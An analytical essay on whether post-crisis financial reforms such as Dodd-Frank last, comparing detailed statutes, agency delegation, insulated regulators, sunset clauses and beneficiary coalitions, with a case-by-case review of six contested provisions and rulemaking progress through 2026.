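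The model fits Coffee's comparison with Europe quite well. He finds that the European Union did less than the United States right after 2008 but has since undone much less. No party operates across the whole Union, and no single election changes who runs it, so lobbyists have far more people to persuade. When more people can block a change, the gridlock interval is wider, which slows both reform and its reversal. This explanation does not depend on how detailed the laws are.

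### Relying on courts for enforcement

A detailed statute does little if the agency stops enforcing it. Congress can reduce this risk by letting private parties sue violators, since an agency head who opposes the law cannot drop their lawsuits.

Farhang (2018), in *Legislating for Litigation*, studied important federal regulatory laws passed between 1947 and 2008. Where Congress relied heavily on civil lawsuits for enforcement, it wrote about twice as much detail into the law and gave the subject more than twice as much attention in hearings. He thinks Congress did this because it has little control over judges. Legislators can question an agency head or threaten the agency's budget, but they can do little about a court that misreads a vague law. Judges are also rarely experts in the subject. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination, relies on courts for enforcement.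 Congress denied the agency that administers it the power to write substantive rules and left remedies to judges.

Farhang also connects the use of lawsuits to distrust between the branches. From the late 1960s, Democrats usually controlled Congress while Republicans usually held the presidency, and private lawsuits helped Congress guard against presidents who might not enforce the law.

But Congress can combine detail with delegation. Farhang (2021) found in *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization* that when Congress relied on lawsuits, it was also much more likely to order agencies to write specific rules. Across all the laws he studied, agencies had some power to make rules, impose penalties or decide cases for 88% of the separate commands.

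Farhang measures detail by counting the words Congress used to say what a law requires or forbids. In a 1949 law on overtime, six lines require employers to pay at least one and a half times the "regular rate", and another 144 lines define that rate and list exemptions. All of these lines count as detail, even though exemptions weaken the law. Farhang's results therefore show how much Congress decided, but not that detailed laws are stricter or last longer.

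### Can Congress write the detail?

In *The Once and Future Legislature*, Bull (2025) concludes that Congress gave agencies at least reasonably detailed instructions about half the time. He examined the statutes cited in the major rules that agencies issued in 2014 and 2018, most of which had an economic impact above $100 million a year. Bull disputes the argument, often made by defenders of delegation, that Congress could not write detailed rules because it has a few thousand staff and the agencies have more than two million. He wrote the report for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian group that brings cases against federal agencies.

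Bull scored each statute on whether it set a measurable goal, specified who was covered and limited how strict the agency could be. A number earned a high score, a limit expressed in words earned a medium score, and an instruction that left the agency almost free to decide for itself earned a low score. He also recorded procedural instructions, such as a duty to consult an advisory committee.

Much depends on the medium category, which requires little detail. In Bull's examples, telling an agency to protect against "unreasonable risks to public health" earns a medium score, while a reference to "protecting public health" earns a low one. Congress's order to the Fed to apply stricter standards to the largest banks, the kind of instruction Kaufman was complaining about, would probably count as reasonably detailed on this scale.

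The sample may also understate what Congress can do. It includes only statutes that agencies cited when they wrote rules, so it misses self-executing provisions, which need no agency rules. But many of the cited statutes are decades old, so they are weak evidence of what the present Congress could write, especially in the months after a crisis. Bull also accepts that Congress almost never sets a number that requires technical fact-finding, such as the permitted amount of lead in drinking water.

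His broader claim is still plausible. Expertise is the usual explanation for delegation, but Stiglitz argues in *Delegating for Trust* that this explanation "falters in many areas". Brown and Kaufman were able to write numerical caps on bank size and leverage, but they lacked the votes to pass them.

### Mistakes, rigidity and lost votes

Even Coffee admits that legislators in a hurry make mistakes. He thinks the $50 billion asset threshold for close supervision of a bank was probably too low, and the $250 billion threshold Congress chose in 2018 may be too high. Romano (2014) argues in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that Congress writes crisis laws with too little information.

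Coffee's other example of a mistake is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after a series of accounting scandals. Its requirements on companies' internal financial controls proved too expensive for smaller firms. The statute required auditors only to "attest to and report on" management's own assessment of the controls, but in 2004 the board that oversees auditors turned this into a full audit. The board began to relax the requirement for smaller companies in 2006. Congress permanently exempted smaller companies in 2010, in Dodd-Frank itself, and exempted newly public ones in 2012. So regulators made much of the mistake, but they also started to correct it before Congress did.

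Lawmakers put some flaws into statutes on purpose, and a number in a statute protects a concession to the industry as firmly as it protects a restriction. The Volcker Rule, as Congress passed it, let a bank put up to 3% of its core capital into hedge funds and private equity funds, as long as it owned no more than 3% of any one fund. Kaufman calculated that a bank with $100 billion in core capital could invest $3 billion of its own money alongside $97 billion from outsiders, and so manage $100 billion in hedge funds.

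Strict rules may also take effect at the wrong time. *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles* (2013) argues that imposing them right after a crash reduces lending just when the economy needs more of it. Legislators can avoid most of this problem by writing a later start date into the law.

Rigidity is harder to fix. Kaufman himself told the Senate that all rules against excessive risk have a half-life, because clever people in finance are paid to find ways around them. Coffee describes American banks trading swaps through foreign subsidiaries that the parent bank did not guarantee, and the CFTC treated those trades as outside its jurisdiction. In the worked example, suppose that such evasion reduces the statute's real effect from 5 to 4. The president at 3 will veto any bill to restore it to 5, so the gridlock that protects the statute from opponents also prevents supporters from repairing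 it.

Agencies may disregard even clear text. *Administrative Law Without Congress* describes agencies rewriting statutes or waiving their requirements without authority, and uses Dodd-Frank as one of its main examples.

Writing a fixed number into a bill can also lose votes, as the defeat of the Brown-Kaufman caps suggests. Calhoun reported that only 29 Democrats supported them, along with three Republicans. Kaufman conceded that the final Act was the best bill that could have won the 60 votes needed.

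If sponsors have to accept a weaker number to get it into the statute, their choice depends on how likely the agency is to weaken its rule later. Suppose they can have a statute with a strictness of 4 or an agency rule with a strictness of 5, and the rule will either stay at 5 or fall to 3. If *p* is the probability that it falls, its expected strictness is 5 − 2*p*, so the statute is stricter on average when *p* is above one half, assuming both versions would pass. If insisting on a number would defeat the bill, the sponsors should compare the agency rule with the law as it stood before the crisis.

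## Three other answers: insulate the regulator, set an expiry date, or create defenders

Sponsors who leave the numbers to an agency can still try to keep a later agency head from weakening them. They usually do this by insulating the agency, or designing it so that later presidents and majorities have little control over it. Romano thinks crisis laws contain too many mistakes to deserve that protection, and wants them to expire unless Congress renews them. The political scientist Eric Patashnik puts less weight on drafting of any kind. He thinks a reform lasts when people have invested in it and would lose something if it ended.

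### Protecting an agency from the next majority

De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, explains the political scientist Terry Moe's view that a winning coalition expects to lose power eventually and knows its opponents will then control any agency it has created. The coalition therefore gives the agency a rigid mandate, staffs it with professionals who will defend their own independence, limits political oversight and gives the courts a larger role. It may also give the agency's leaders fixed terms and limit how many of them can come from one party.

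On this view, the statutory limits that Kaufman wanted are one kind of insulation among several. Every kind has the drawback that the winners give up control of the agency along with everyone else. They may also end up with a clumsy agency. Moe thinks they accept "structures that appear strange and incongruous" to keep their opponents out.

De Figueiredo objects that Moe treats uncertainty about elections as a constant, when some groups can expect to win far more often than others. In de Figueiredo's model, two groups take power at random, and whichever is in power can overturn the other's program. The first time a group holds power, it can also insulate its own program, which makes the program less valuable but permanent.

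In a simplified version, a program is worth 1 a year to its sponsors while they hold power and nothing while their opponents do, because the opponents overturn it. Insulating the program makes it worth 0.7 every year, whoever holds power. A group that expects to hold power 40% of the time would average 0.4 without insulation, so it insulates, while a group that expects to hold power 80% of the time would average 0.8, so it does not. De Figueiredo concludes that the groups with the weakest electoral prospects are the most likely to insulate their programs.

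He also finds that evenly matched groups can sometimes do without insulation, because each has a reason to leave the other's programs alone when the other could soon retaliate. But American parties have been closely matched for decades, and sixteen years of attempts to repeal Dodd-Frank suggest little such restraint. His prediction about weak groups fits the evidence better. Consumer advocates seldom beat the banks, and when they got their own bureau in 2010, it had insulated funding, which does not depend on a yearly vote of Congress.

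### Do insulated agencies last longer?

The model assumes that insulation is permanent, but a new majority can repeal a fixed term like any other statutory provision. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) tested how durable insulation is, using data on 423 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997, excluding purely advisory bodies. By the end of 1997, the government had abolished or substantially reorganized 250 of them, or 59%. The median agency had lasted ten years.

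Lewis then estimated how protective features affected an agency's lifespan. He controlled for its function and size, whether its creators meant it to be temporary, and whether different parties held Congress and the presidency when it began.

| Feature | Agencies with it | Estimated chance of lasting fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute, not by executive action | 42% | 20 to 30 percentage points higher |
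| Exempt from normal White House review of its budget request | 9% | About 60%, compared with 20% for other agencies |
| Fixed terms for its leaders | 14% | About 35%, compared with 25% |
| A limit on how many leaders can come from one party | 5% | More than twice as high |

In the model behind these figures, the logarithm of an agency's lifespan follows a bell curve. The chance that an agency lasts *t* years is then 1 − Φ(*z*), where *z* = (ln *t* − *u*)/σ and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. Here *u* is the average log lifespan of agencies with the same features, and σ is the spread around that average (1.39). For an agency with a 20% chance of lasting fifty years, *z* is 0.84. Exemption from budget review adds 1.41 to *u*, which lowers *z* to −0.17 and raises the chance to about 57%. Fixed terms add only 0.43, which raises a 25% chance to about 36%.

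The evidence on fixed terms is weak. The standard error of that estimate is 0.33, so the true effect could easily be zero, and the result lost statistical significance in two of the four alternative models that included fixed terms. Being a regulator seems to have mattered more. Regulatory agencies had about a 48% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 25% for other agencies.

The budget result is much stronger, but it comes from a very mixed group of 39 agencies, including Amtrak, the Congressional Budget Office and the mortgage company Freddie Mac. The appendix lists only seven whose own statutes gave them the exemption. Freddie Mac counts as a survivor because it was still operating in 1997, though the government had to take it over in 2008.

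Lewis also measures the survival of organizations, which may differ greatly from the survival of their policies. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it abolished four narcotics agencies. They count as four terminations, although federal drug enforcement became stronger. Most abolished agencies pass their work to another agency, as the Office of Thrift Supervision did under Dodd-Frank.

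He explains the results by arguing that a new president cannot easily shift the policies of insulated agencies, so they stay closer to what the typical member of Congress wants and Congress has less reason to abolish them. He had no measure of agency policy to test this. If he is right, insulation protects a reform from presidents better than from a Congress that has changed its mind.

### Independence from the industry

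An agency can be protected from the president and still do what the industry wants. In a 2010 Texas Law Review article on agency design, Rachel Barkow argues that lawyers pay too much attention to whether the president can fire an agency's head. Lawmakers often make an agency independent to help it stand up to well-funded companies on behalf of an unorganized public.

She finds the traditional protections useful but limited. Many independent agencies have several commissioners with staggered terms, so that a new president cannot replace them all at once. But presidents who took over from the other party have generally had a majority within thirteen or fourteen months. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush needed about twenty. A new president can often choose a new chair much sooner, and the chair usually controls the staff and agenda.

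Presidents had exempted independent agencies from White House review of their rules only because they wanted to avoid a constitutional fight, so the executive order of February 2025 could end most of that exemption without a vote in Congress.

Barkow lists five further protections, which she calls "equalizing factors" because they help an agency that faces pressure from only one side:

- money that does not come through the usual budget process
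- rules about who can run the agency and where its officials can work afterward
- its relationship with other federal agencies, which may be able to get in its way
- its relationship with state officials, who may be able to enforce the law too
- political tools, such as the ability to publish information that attracts public attention, powerful patrons, and advocates for the public inside the agency

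Her example of what happens without them is the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Its commissioners have fixed terms, and it can send its budget request to Congress at the same time as to the White House, but it still went decades without a budget increase. In Lewis's data, the commission is an insulated agency that survived, so an agency can contribute to his result while having too little money to do its job.

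Separate funding can also backfire. The Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, relied on fees from the institutions they regulated. Those institutions could switch regulators and take their fees with them, which gave both offices a reason to be lenient. Insulated funding therefore works only if firms cannot choose their regulator.

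The main objection to insulation is democratic. Voters elect a president partly to change what the government does, and insulation is meant to prevent that. In 2010 the Supreme Court considered a board that oversees auditors, whose members could be fired only for good cause by SEC commissioners who had the same protection. The Court rejected this double protection by five votes to four. *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise* quotes its warning that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability". The Court has since gone further in letting presidents remove agency heads, so fixed terms now offer less protection than they did in the period Lewis studied.

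Harry Truman held both views at different times. As a senator in the late 1930s, he wanted an independent commission to regulate the waterways because "transportation should be no political football". According to Lewis, Truman complained as president that transport policy was fragmented and unresponsive, and came to support a single department that would answer to him.

Barkow accepts that insulating an agency makes it less accountable, but thinks this is worthwhile where industry pressure is one-sided. A narrow mission makes insulation easier to defend because it leaves unelected officials less to decide. But reformers may not get the chance to insulate an agency. In *Agency Hygiene* (2010), a reply to Barkow's article, Nicholas Bagley points out that Congress may take a very long time to redesign an agency that an industry already dominates. A crisis is one of the few occasions when Congress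 might act.

### Making a crisis law expire

Insulation helps only if the reform is worth keeping. Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, argues that Congress cannot know whether it is when legislating in a crisis. Legislators have to be seen to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they adopt proposals already prepared for a different problem. For instance, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rule on internal financial controls came from a 1991 law on banks. Congress applied it to public companies of every size without analyzing what it would cost them.

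Mistakes like this then last a long time. Congress took eleven years to make fairly small changes to a 1977 law on foreign bribery.

She does not think delegation solves the problem. The Basel Committee's regulators had expertise, time and little press attention, but they still gave mortgages and government debt favorable treatment in their capital standards. Banks around the world bought large amounts of the same assets. Politics also affected the definition of capital. Japan wanted to count deferred tax assets, the United States wanted to count rights to service mortgages, and France and Germany wanted to count minority stakes in other financial firms. The negotiators accepted all three.

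Romano therefore wants crisis laws to include a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. She suggests five or six years. The statute would also set criteria for judging the results, such as whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses were paying more for credit. A panel of outside experts would recommend renewal, revision or repeal. If the responsible committees did not act by a deadline, the panel's proposal would go to the House and Senate floors automatically.

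The best evidence for this comes from the states. In the late 1970s, 35 legislatures passed laws that put agencies up for periodic review. Many states later dropped the reviews because they took so much time and money, but more than twenty still had some version of them when she was writing. She reports, mostly from qualitative assessments, that the reviews eliminated some agencies, though no major ones, and improved others. Congress also gave the CFTC an expiry date when it created the commission in 1974, and has kept renewing it.

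The Patriot Act is a closer parallel because it too was a crisis law, passed soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some of its most controversial powers had expiry dates. Blackman (2011), in *Regulating After Crises*, credits these dates with forcing a calmer debate later and wishes Sarbanes-Oxley had included them. *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking* notes that Congress added privacy protections when it renewed the Patriot Act in 2006. But the security agencies wanted to keep the expiring powers and could lobby for renewal. With a banking law, the best-organized group would often prefer to let it lapse.

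This is Coffee's main objection. He expects financial firms to dominate any review. He also thinks sunsets are unnecessary, since Congress or the agencies usually trim excessive rules fairly quickly.

The gridlock interval example shows how much an expiry date could matter. A statute at 5 stayed at 5 because the president at 3 and a senator at 6 could each block changes. If that statute expires, doing nothing leaves policy at 0, so supporters of regulation need to pass a bill, and they need 60 senators to advance it. If the senator who could supply the 41st vote against renewal wants 1, that senator prefers no law to any law above 2, and the strictest renewal that can pass is just under 2. If the same senator wanted 3, the median member of Congress could get a renewal at 4.

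An expiry date is therefore much riskier than it looks, because sponsors must set it without knowing who will be in the Senate when the law expires. Romano recommends streamlined voting, which would reduce the risk if it included an exemption from the filibuster.

She has a reasonable answer to the claim that industry would dominate. Labor unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers also lobby on financial rules, in quiet times as well as in crises, and businesses often disagree with one another. She also thinks Coffee contradicts himself by saying that the industry gets agencies to water down rules and then trusting those agencies to fix bad laws. If the agencies are that weak, a public review in Congress should be an improvement. But even a review that is more open than rulemaking can strengthen the law's opponents, because they win if nothing passes.

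Delegated rules complicate the timing. By July 2014, four years after Dodd-Frank passed, agencies had finished only about half of the rules it required, so a review in the fifth year would have had little to assess. Romano would allow postponement, but she also thinks Congress could take a long delay as a sign that the rule was a bad idea. That would give a rule's opponents more reason to stall it, and she herself blames intensive lobbying for much of the delay. She is more persuasive when she argues that companies might fight less hard over a rule if they knew they would get another chance to change it.

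Law professors disagree about how much legislators learn from these reviews. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that laws that lapse without a new vote make up a significant share of Congress's work, and he favors them for newly recognized risks. Kysar (2011) doubts that expiry dates generally give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Tax law gives some support to her view, since Congress usually extends its many expiring tax breaks as a matter of routine.

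### Giving people a reason to defend it

How well a statute protects a reform depends on how hard it is to pass a new statute. In a parliamentary system with two main parties, a new government can rewrite almost anything. Lewis writes that Moe and his colleague Michael Caldwell suggest governments in such systems instead deliver benefits early, spread them widely and help the beneficiaries organize, so that taking the benefits away becomes politically painful.

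Patashnik applies a similar idea to the United States in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), which follows major reforms in the years after they passed. He thinks a reform lasts if it breaks up the coalition that supported the old policy and leads people to make investments that depend on the new one.

Airline deregulation is his clearest success. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress phased out those powers and then abolished the board, so airlines that disliked competition had no friendly regulator to go back to. New airlines entered the market, and the older ones reorganized their networks around hub airports. After a few years, hardly any airline would have gained from a return to the old system. Congress abolished the board even though its members had fixed terms and the number from any one party was limited.

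Another success was the market in pollution permits that Congress created in 1990 to reduce acid rain. Power companies bought cleaner fuel or equipment and saved their unused permits, which would have been worthless if Congress had ended the program. This gave an industry that might have fought the law a financial interest in keeping it. But by about 2012, court rulings and newer regulations had pushed the price of the permits close to zero.

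The Tax Reform Act of 1986 had no such defenders. Congress cut the top income tax rate from 50% to 28% and paid for it by closing tax breaks. Most taxpayers gained a little, but few organized to defend the reform, while every industry that had lost a tax break wanted it back. Congress raised the top rate in 1990 and again in 1993, and added many new breaks over the years. It had written the 1986 rates and rules into the statute in great detail, which suggests that detailed drafting alone is not enough to make a reform last.

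Patashnik's argument is much easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. A handful of cases cannot show how often reforms with strong defenders fail, and legislators may not be able to tell who will invest in response to a reform. Some reforms, such as Coffee's political orphans, may have no natural defenders. A bank that has raised more capital to satisfy a rule will usually still be glad to see the rule relaxed. Dodd-Frank's swaps rules are more likely to have defenders, because clearinghouses earn fees from the trades the law sends them.

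### Who is in power later

Larger studies suggest that much also depends on later elections. In a 2010 article, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked spending on every federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003. Programs were more likely to shrink or end when the partisan makeup of Congress moved away from that of the Congress that had passed them. This coalitional drift affected programs that already had beneficiaries.

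Lewis finds something similar for the presidency. In any given year, an agency was about 65% more likely to be abolished or reorganized if the White House had passed to a different party since the agency was created. A change of party in the House had a smaller, statistically insignificant effect. The risk was also about 60% higher when one party controlled both branches, presumably because both must usually agree to abolish an agency.

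The circumstances in which a law passes may also affect whether it lasts. In a 2008 article on major postwar laws, Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found that Congress tended to amend a law sooner if it had passed under divided government, possibly because such laws contain more compromises that neither side likes. Lewis found no comparable effect on the lifespan of agencies. Amendments can also strengthen or repair a law, so a law that Congress amends often may work better than one it has left alone while firms found ways around it.

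## Whether the delegated rules were written, and whether they lasted

A delegated rule protects nobody until an agency writes it, and Dodd-Frank's agencies were badly behind at first. After two years, they had met 123 of the 398 rulemaking requirements, according to Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012). Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013) gave only slightly better figures. Over about the next two and a half years, the agencies met another 109.

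| Date | Requirements met by a final rule | Deadlines that had passed | Passed deadlines still unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 123 of 398 (30.9%) | 221 | 136 (61.5%) |
| July 2013 | 158 of 398 (39.7%) | 279 | 172 (61.6%) |
| July 2014 | 208 of 398 (52.3%) | 280 | 127 (45.4%) |
| December 2014 | 231 of 395 (58.5%) | 277 | 101 (36.5%) |
| December 2015 | 267 of 390 (68.5%) | 271 | 67 (24.7%) |
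| July 2016 | 274 of 390 (70.3%) | 271 | 61 (22.5%) |
| July 2017 | 280 of 390 (71.8%) | Not given | Not given |

These figures understate how often agencies were late, because Davis Polk counts a deadline as met once the agency issues a final rule, even if the rule is overdue. Between July 2013 and July 2014, the number of deadlines counted as met rose from 107 to 153, although only one more deadline passed in that time.

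Progress had nearly stopped before Donald Trump took office. Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016) shows that agencies met seven requirements in roughly the first half of 2016. They met six in the following year. In July 2017, Davis Polk dropped its usual progress report because most regulators had paused their work on the Act. Agencies had still not proposed rules for 80 of the requirements, the same number as a year earlier.

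The best count for later years covers only the SEC. It had adopted rules for 67 of the Act's mandatory provisions by July 2020, according to JD Supra's *Dodd-Frank's 10th Anniversary* (2020). By February 2026, the SEC's *Implementing the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* listed adopted rules for 81 of the 86 provisions, including four only partly covered. The additions include a 2022 rule that makes listed companies take back executives' bonuses if the accounts behind them were wrong. An administration can therefore still carry out an order to write a rule after an earlier one has ignored it.

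### Why some agencies finished sooner

By the end of 2014, the CFTC had met 50 of its 60 requirements, or 83%. The SEC had met 59%, the three main bank regulators 57% and all other agencies 46%, according to Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* for that quarter. The CFTC came first even though it lacked the bank regulators' insulated funding, so funding does not explain the order.

Leadership and the number of agencies involved probably explain more of it. Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC until January 2014, pushed rules out quickly. Fortune's *Four years on, Dodd-Frank is still unfinished* puts the commission's total at 50 in July 2014, so it added none in the rest of that year. Because of the earlier speed, the CFTC had to issue many letters promising not to enforce requirements that firms could not yet meet. Bank regulators had to write many of their rules jointly, and since Davis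 Polk counts a joint rule once for each agency, one disagreement could leave several requirements unmet in its tally.

Public Citizen calculated in *Despite Trimming Its Rulemaking Goals, SEC Still Misses Deadlines* that the SEC would not finish until 2020 at its pace at the time. The estimate proved optimistic, since 18 provisions were still outstanding in July 2020.

### What happens when an agency misses a deadline

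An agency that misses a rulemaking deadline usually keeps its powers and budget, and firms carry on under the old law. Congress made an exception for mortgages, where a statutory hammer (a default rule that takes effect if the agency is late) gave the new consumer bureau a strong reason to finish on time.

Many of the deadlines were also unrealistic. Congress set many of them for the Act's first anniversary, and InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011) reported a projection that agencies would miss 105 in three weeks. Missing a deadline causes an agency little embarrassment when nearly every other agency is late too.

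When an agency delays a rule, people who want it can sue, but firms that benefit from the delay have no reason to. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed". However, plaintiffs need standing, the case may take years, and a judge who agrees with them will normally set a timetable without telling the agency how strict the rule must be.

### Six contested provisions

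The six provisions in this table were among the most disputed in the Act. They show how opponents undo delegated rules, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

| Provision | How it lost force | What remained in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volcker Rule on banks' own trading | New rulemaking in 2019 and 2020 | The statutory ban, with looser tests and more exemptions |
| Incentive pay at financial firms | Six agencies never agreed on a rule | An order to write one |
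| Payments by oil, gas and mining firms | A court ruling, then CRA disapproval | A weaker rule from 2020 |
| Arbitration clauses in consumer contracts | CRA disapproval | Permission to write a substantially different rule |
| Small-business lending data | Long delay, then new rulemaking | A narrower rule that starts in 2028 |
| Supervision of large non-bank firms | A court ruling, then votes to release firms | The power to designate firms, but no firms under it |

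### The Volcker Rule

Congress banned banks from speculating on their own account but let them buy securities to serve customers or hedge risks. Five agencies had to define the difference, and they did not adopt their rule until December 2013. The ban affected banks well before then. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan began closing their separate speculative trading desks in 2010, soon after the Act passed.

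Under the 2013 rule, regulators presumed that a position was speculative if the bank held it for less than 60 days, unless the bank could show otherwise. WilmerHale's *Financial Regulators Issue Proposed Rulemaking Revising Volcker Rule Restrictions and Compliance Requirements* (2018) describes the broad revision that the agencies proposed in June 2018. The version they adopted in 2019 replaced that presumption with one that positions held for 60 days or longer were not speculative. It also limited the most demanding compliance program to banks with at least $20 billion in trading assets and liabilities. GlobalCapital's *Volcker rule undergoes slimming regime* described the changes as both a simplification and a watering down.

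Both descriptions are fair. Daniel Tarullo, who had led the Fed's work on bank regulation under President Obama, said in 2017 that experience had convinced him the rule was too complicated. The drafters of Dodd-Frank had wanted regulators to learn from experience like this. But the rule was changed by appointees of a president who had promised to dismantle the Act, and they gave banks more freedom as well as less paperwork.

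In 2020, the agencies also loosened the limits on fund ownership by exempting venture capital funds and funds that make loans. National banks still needed permission under other banking laws to invest in venture capital. According to Newsroom America, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency confirmed on December 2, 2026, that these banks could take non-controlling stakes and rescinded its 2021 guidance on the subject. It did this by letter, which is much quicker than changing a rule.

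### Bankers' pay

Section 956 ordered six agencies to write joint rules against bonuses that encourage inappropriate risks at financial firms with at least $1 billion in assets. American Banker's *GAO* quotes a letter in which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reminded legislators that the deadline was April 21, 2011. The agencies published proposals in 2011 and 2016. The 2016 proposal would have made senior executives at the largest firms wait at least four years for 60% of most of their incentive pay.

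Pressure for a rule grew after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. The next year, the FDIC and some of the other agencies approved a new proposal, but the Fed and the SEC did not join them. Martin Gruenberg, who chaired the FDIC, acknowledged that the proposal could go ahead only if all six agencies adopted it, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). His vice chairman, Travis Hill, called the decision to advance it "extremely odd". The six agencies never all adopted it, so it did not appear in the Federal Register, and the FDIC (2025) listed it among proposals to withdraw. In 2025, the SEC moved its part of the work to its long-term agenda (*Reg Flex Agenda*, 2025), and in February 2026 it still listed the rule as only proposed.

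In the gridlock example, a statute lasted because several people could block a change. Section 956 gave six agencies the power to block a rule that did not exist yet, which kept things as they were before the crisis. The SEC's 2022 rule on taking back bonuses also concerned executives' pay and took more than ten years, but the SEC could adopt it alone.

The order to write joint rules had some indirect effect. Gruenberg said the banking agencies had continued to examine bonuses through ordinary supervision. But supervisors can relax that scrutiny without announcing it, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether they have.

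### Two rules that Congress canceled

Section 1504 required the SEC to make oil, gas and mining companies disclose what they paid to governments. A federal judge struck down the SEC's first rule in 2013. The aid group Oxfam then sued to speed up a replacement, which the SEC adopted in June 2016, late enough for the next Congress to cancel it under the CRA. President Trump signed the resolution canceling the rule on February 14, 2017.

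Section 1504 still required the SEC to write a rule, but the CRA prohibited one that was substantially the same as the 2016 rule. The commission proposed a new version in December 2019 without Democratic support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Unfinished Dodd-Frank Rules to Watch at SEC in 2020* (2019). It adopted that version a year later. The 2016 rule would generally have made companies report payments for each contract or license. The new one lets them combine similar projects across a state or province, so people living near a mine may not be able to find out the payments for that mine alone. Companies filed their first reports in 2024, fourteen years after the Act.

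Congress cancelled the consumer bureau's rule on arbitration, and the bureau did not replace it. Many banks' contracts require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator and prevent them from joining a class action. Dodd-Frank told the bureau to study these clauses and allowed it to restrict them. In July 2017, when an Obama appointee still ran the bureau, it issued a rule that would have stopped companies from using the clauses to block class actions. The Senate voted 51 to 50 to cancel the rule, with Vice President Mike Pence breaking the tie, and Trump signed the resolution on November 1.

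Opponents would have needed 60 votes to get an ordinary bill past a filibuster, and they had far fewer. The resolution did not affect the Act's ban on mandatory arbitration in home mortgages, because that ban was written into the statute.

An order to write a rule therefore protects better against the CRA than permission to write one. Congress canceled the SEC's rule under section 1504, but the SEC still had to write another. The consumer bureau doesn't have to try again on arbitration, and if it does, it has to find a substantially different way to help the same customers.

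### Small-business lending data

Section 1071 requires lenders to report credit applications from small businesses and from women-owned and minority-owned businesses, so that regulators can look for discrimination. The consumer bureau had not yet proposed a rule when the California Reinvestment Coalition and other plaintiffs sued it in 2019. The bureau had no enforceable deadline until the parties settled in 2020 on a court-supervised process for setting deadlines. Bucci (2022) traces that process in *California Reinvestment Coalition v. CFPB*. The bureau published its proposal 29 days before the court's deadline and its final rule on March 30, 2023, one day before the deadline for that step.

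Congress then voted to cancel the rule, but President Biden vetoed the resolution, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Finalizes Revised 1071 Rule* (2026) notes. Lenders sued in three places and won delays for themselves. The bureau postponed the rule for everyone in 2024 and again in 2025, then replaced it on May 1, 2026. Under the new version, lenders do not have to start collecting data until January 2028, according to the CFPB's *Small business lending rulemaking*.

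Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Issues Final Section 1071 Rule* (2026) describes what the bureau cut from its 2023 rule. That rule covered lenders that made at least 100 small-business loans a year, and the new one raises the threshold to 1,000. The revenue limit for a small business fell from $5 million to $1 million. The new rule exempts farm loans and merchant cash advances, in which a business sells a share of its future revenue for a lump sum. Lenders no longer have to report what they charged or why they turned an applicant down.

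The bureau kept the data items that Congress had listed in the statute. It dropped most of the items it had added using the discretion the statute gave it, keeping only the applicant's industry, time in business and number of principal owners. This is about as direct a comparison as Dodd-Frank offers, because the same officials revised both kinds of items in the same rule. But the statutory list did not protect the rule's coverage of lenders, because Congress had also allowed the bureau to exempt them.

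The bureau says it is starting small, and compares its approach to the federal law on mortgage data, which began in 1975 and became more demanding over time. It expects the lower revenue limit to cover 92% to 93% of small businesses. The threshold for lenders may matter more, since a business that borrows from an exempt lender will not appear in the data even if its revenue is under the limit. A later director could lower the threshold again, but would have to go through another rulemaking and probably more lawsuits.

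### Large firms that are not banks

AIG was an insurer, so the Fed did not supervise it before its rescue in 2008. Dodd-Frank let the new council of regulators place a non-bank firm under the Fed's supervision if its failure could threaten the financial system. These designations are decisions about single firms, not rules, but they depend on later appointees much as rules do.

The council designated AIG, the lending company GE Capital and the insurer Prudential in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge overturned its designation because the council had ignored the costs to the company and departed from its own guidance. The Obama administration appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the appeal in 2018.

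GE Capital won its release in 2016 by selling most of its business. This was arguably a success for the law, since a dangerous firm shrank to escape supervision. AIG had also shrunk a good deal when the council released it in 2017. Prudential had not shrunk in the same way, but the council, which had new members, released it anyway in October 2018, leaving no firms on the list.

In 2019, the council said it would try to deal with risky activities first and would designate a firm only if the expected benefits justified the costs. The Biden administration's council withdrew that approach in 2023 but designated no firms. The power is still in the statute, but to use it, a future council would have to build a case against a large company that can afford to fight for years.

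### The rules that lasted

Most of Dodd-Frank's rules attracted much less attention than these six, and many are still in force. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Dodd-Frank at Six Years* (September 2016) claimed that nearly all the major elements of reform were in place. The Obama administration was assessing its own work, but the completion figures broadly support the claim.

Swaps clearing is the clearest success. In a privately traded swap, each side depends on the other to pay. A clearinghouse stands between them, collects collateral from both and absorbs the loss if one defaults. In 2012, the CFTC required traders to clear the most common interest-rate swaps and some credit derivatives, and that requirement is still in force.

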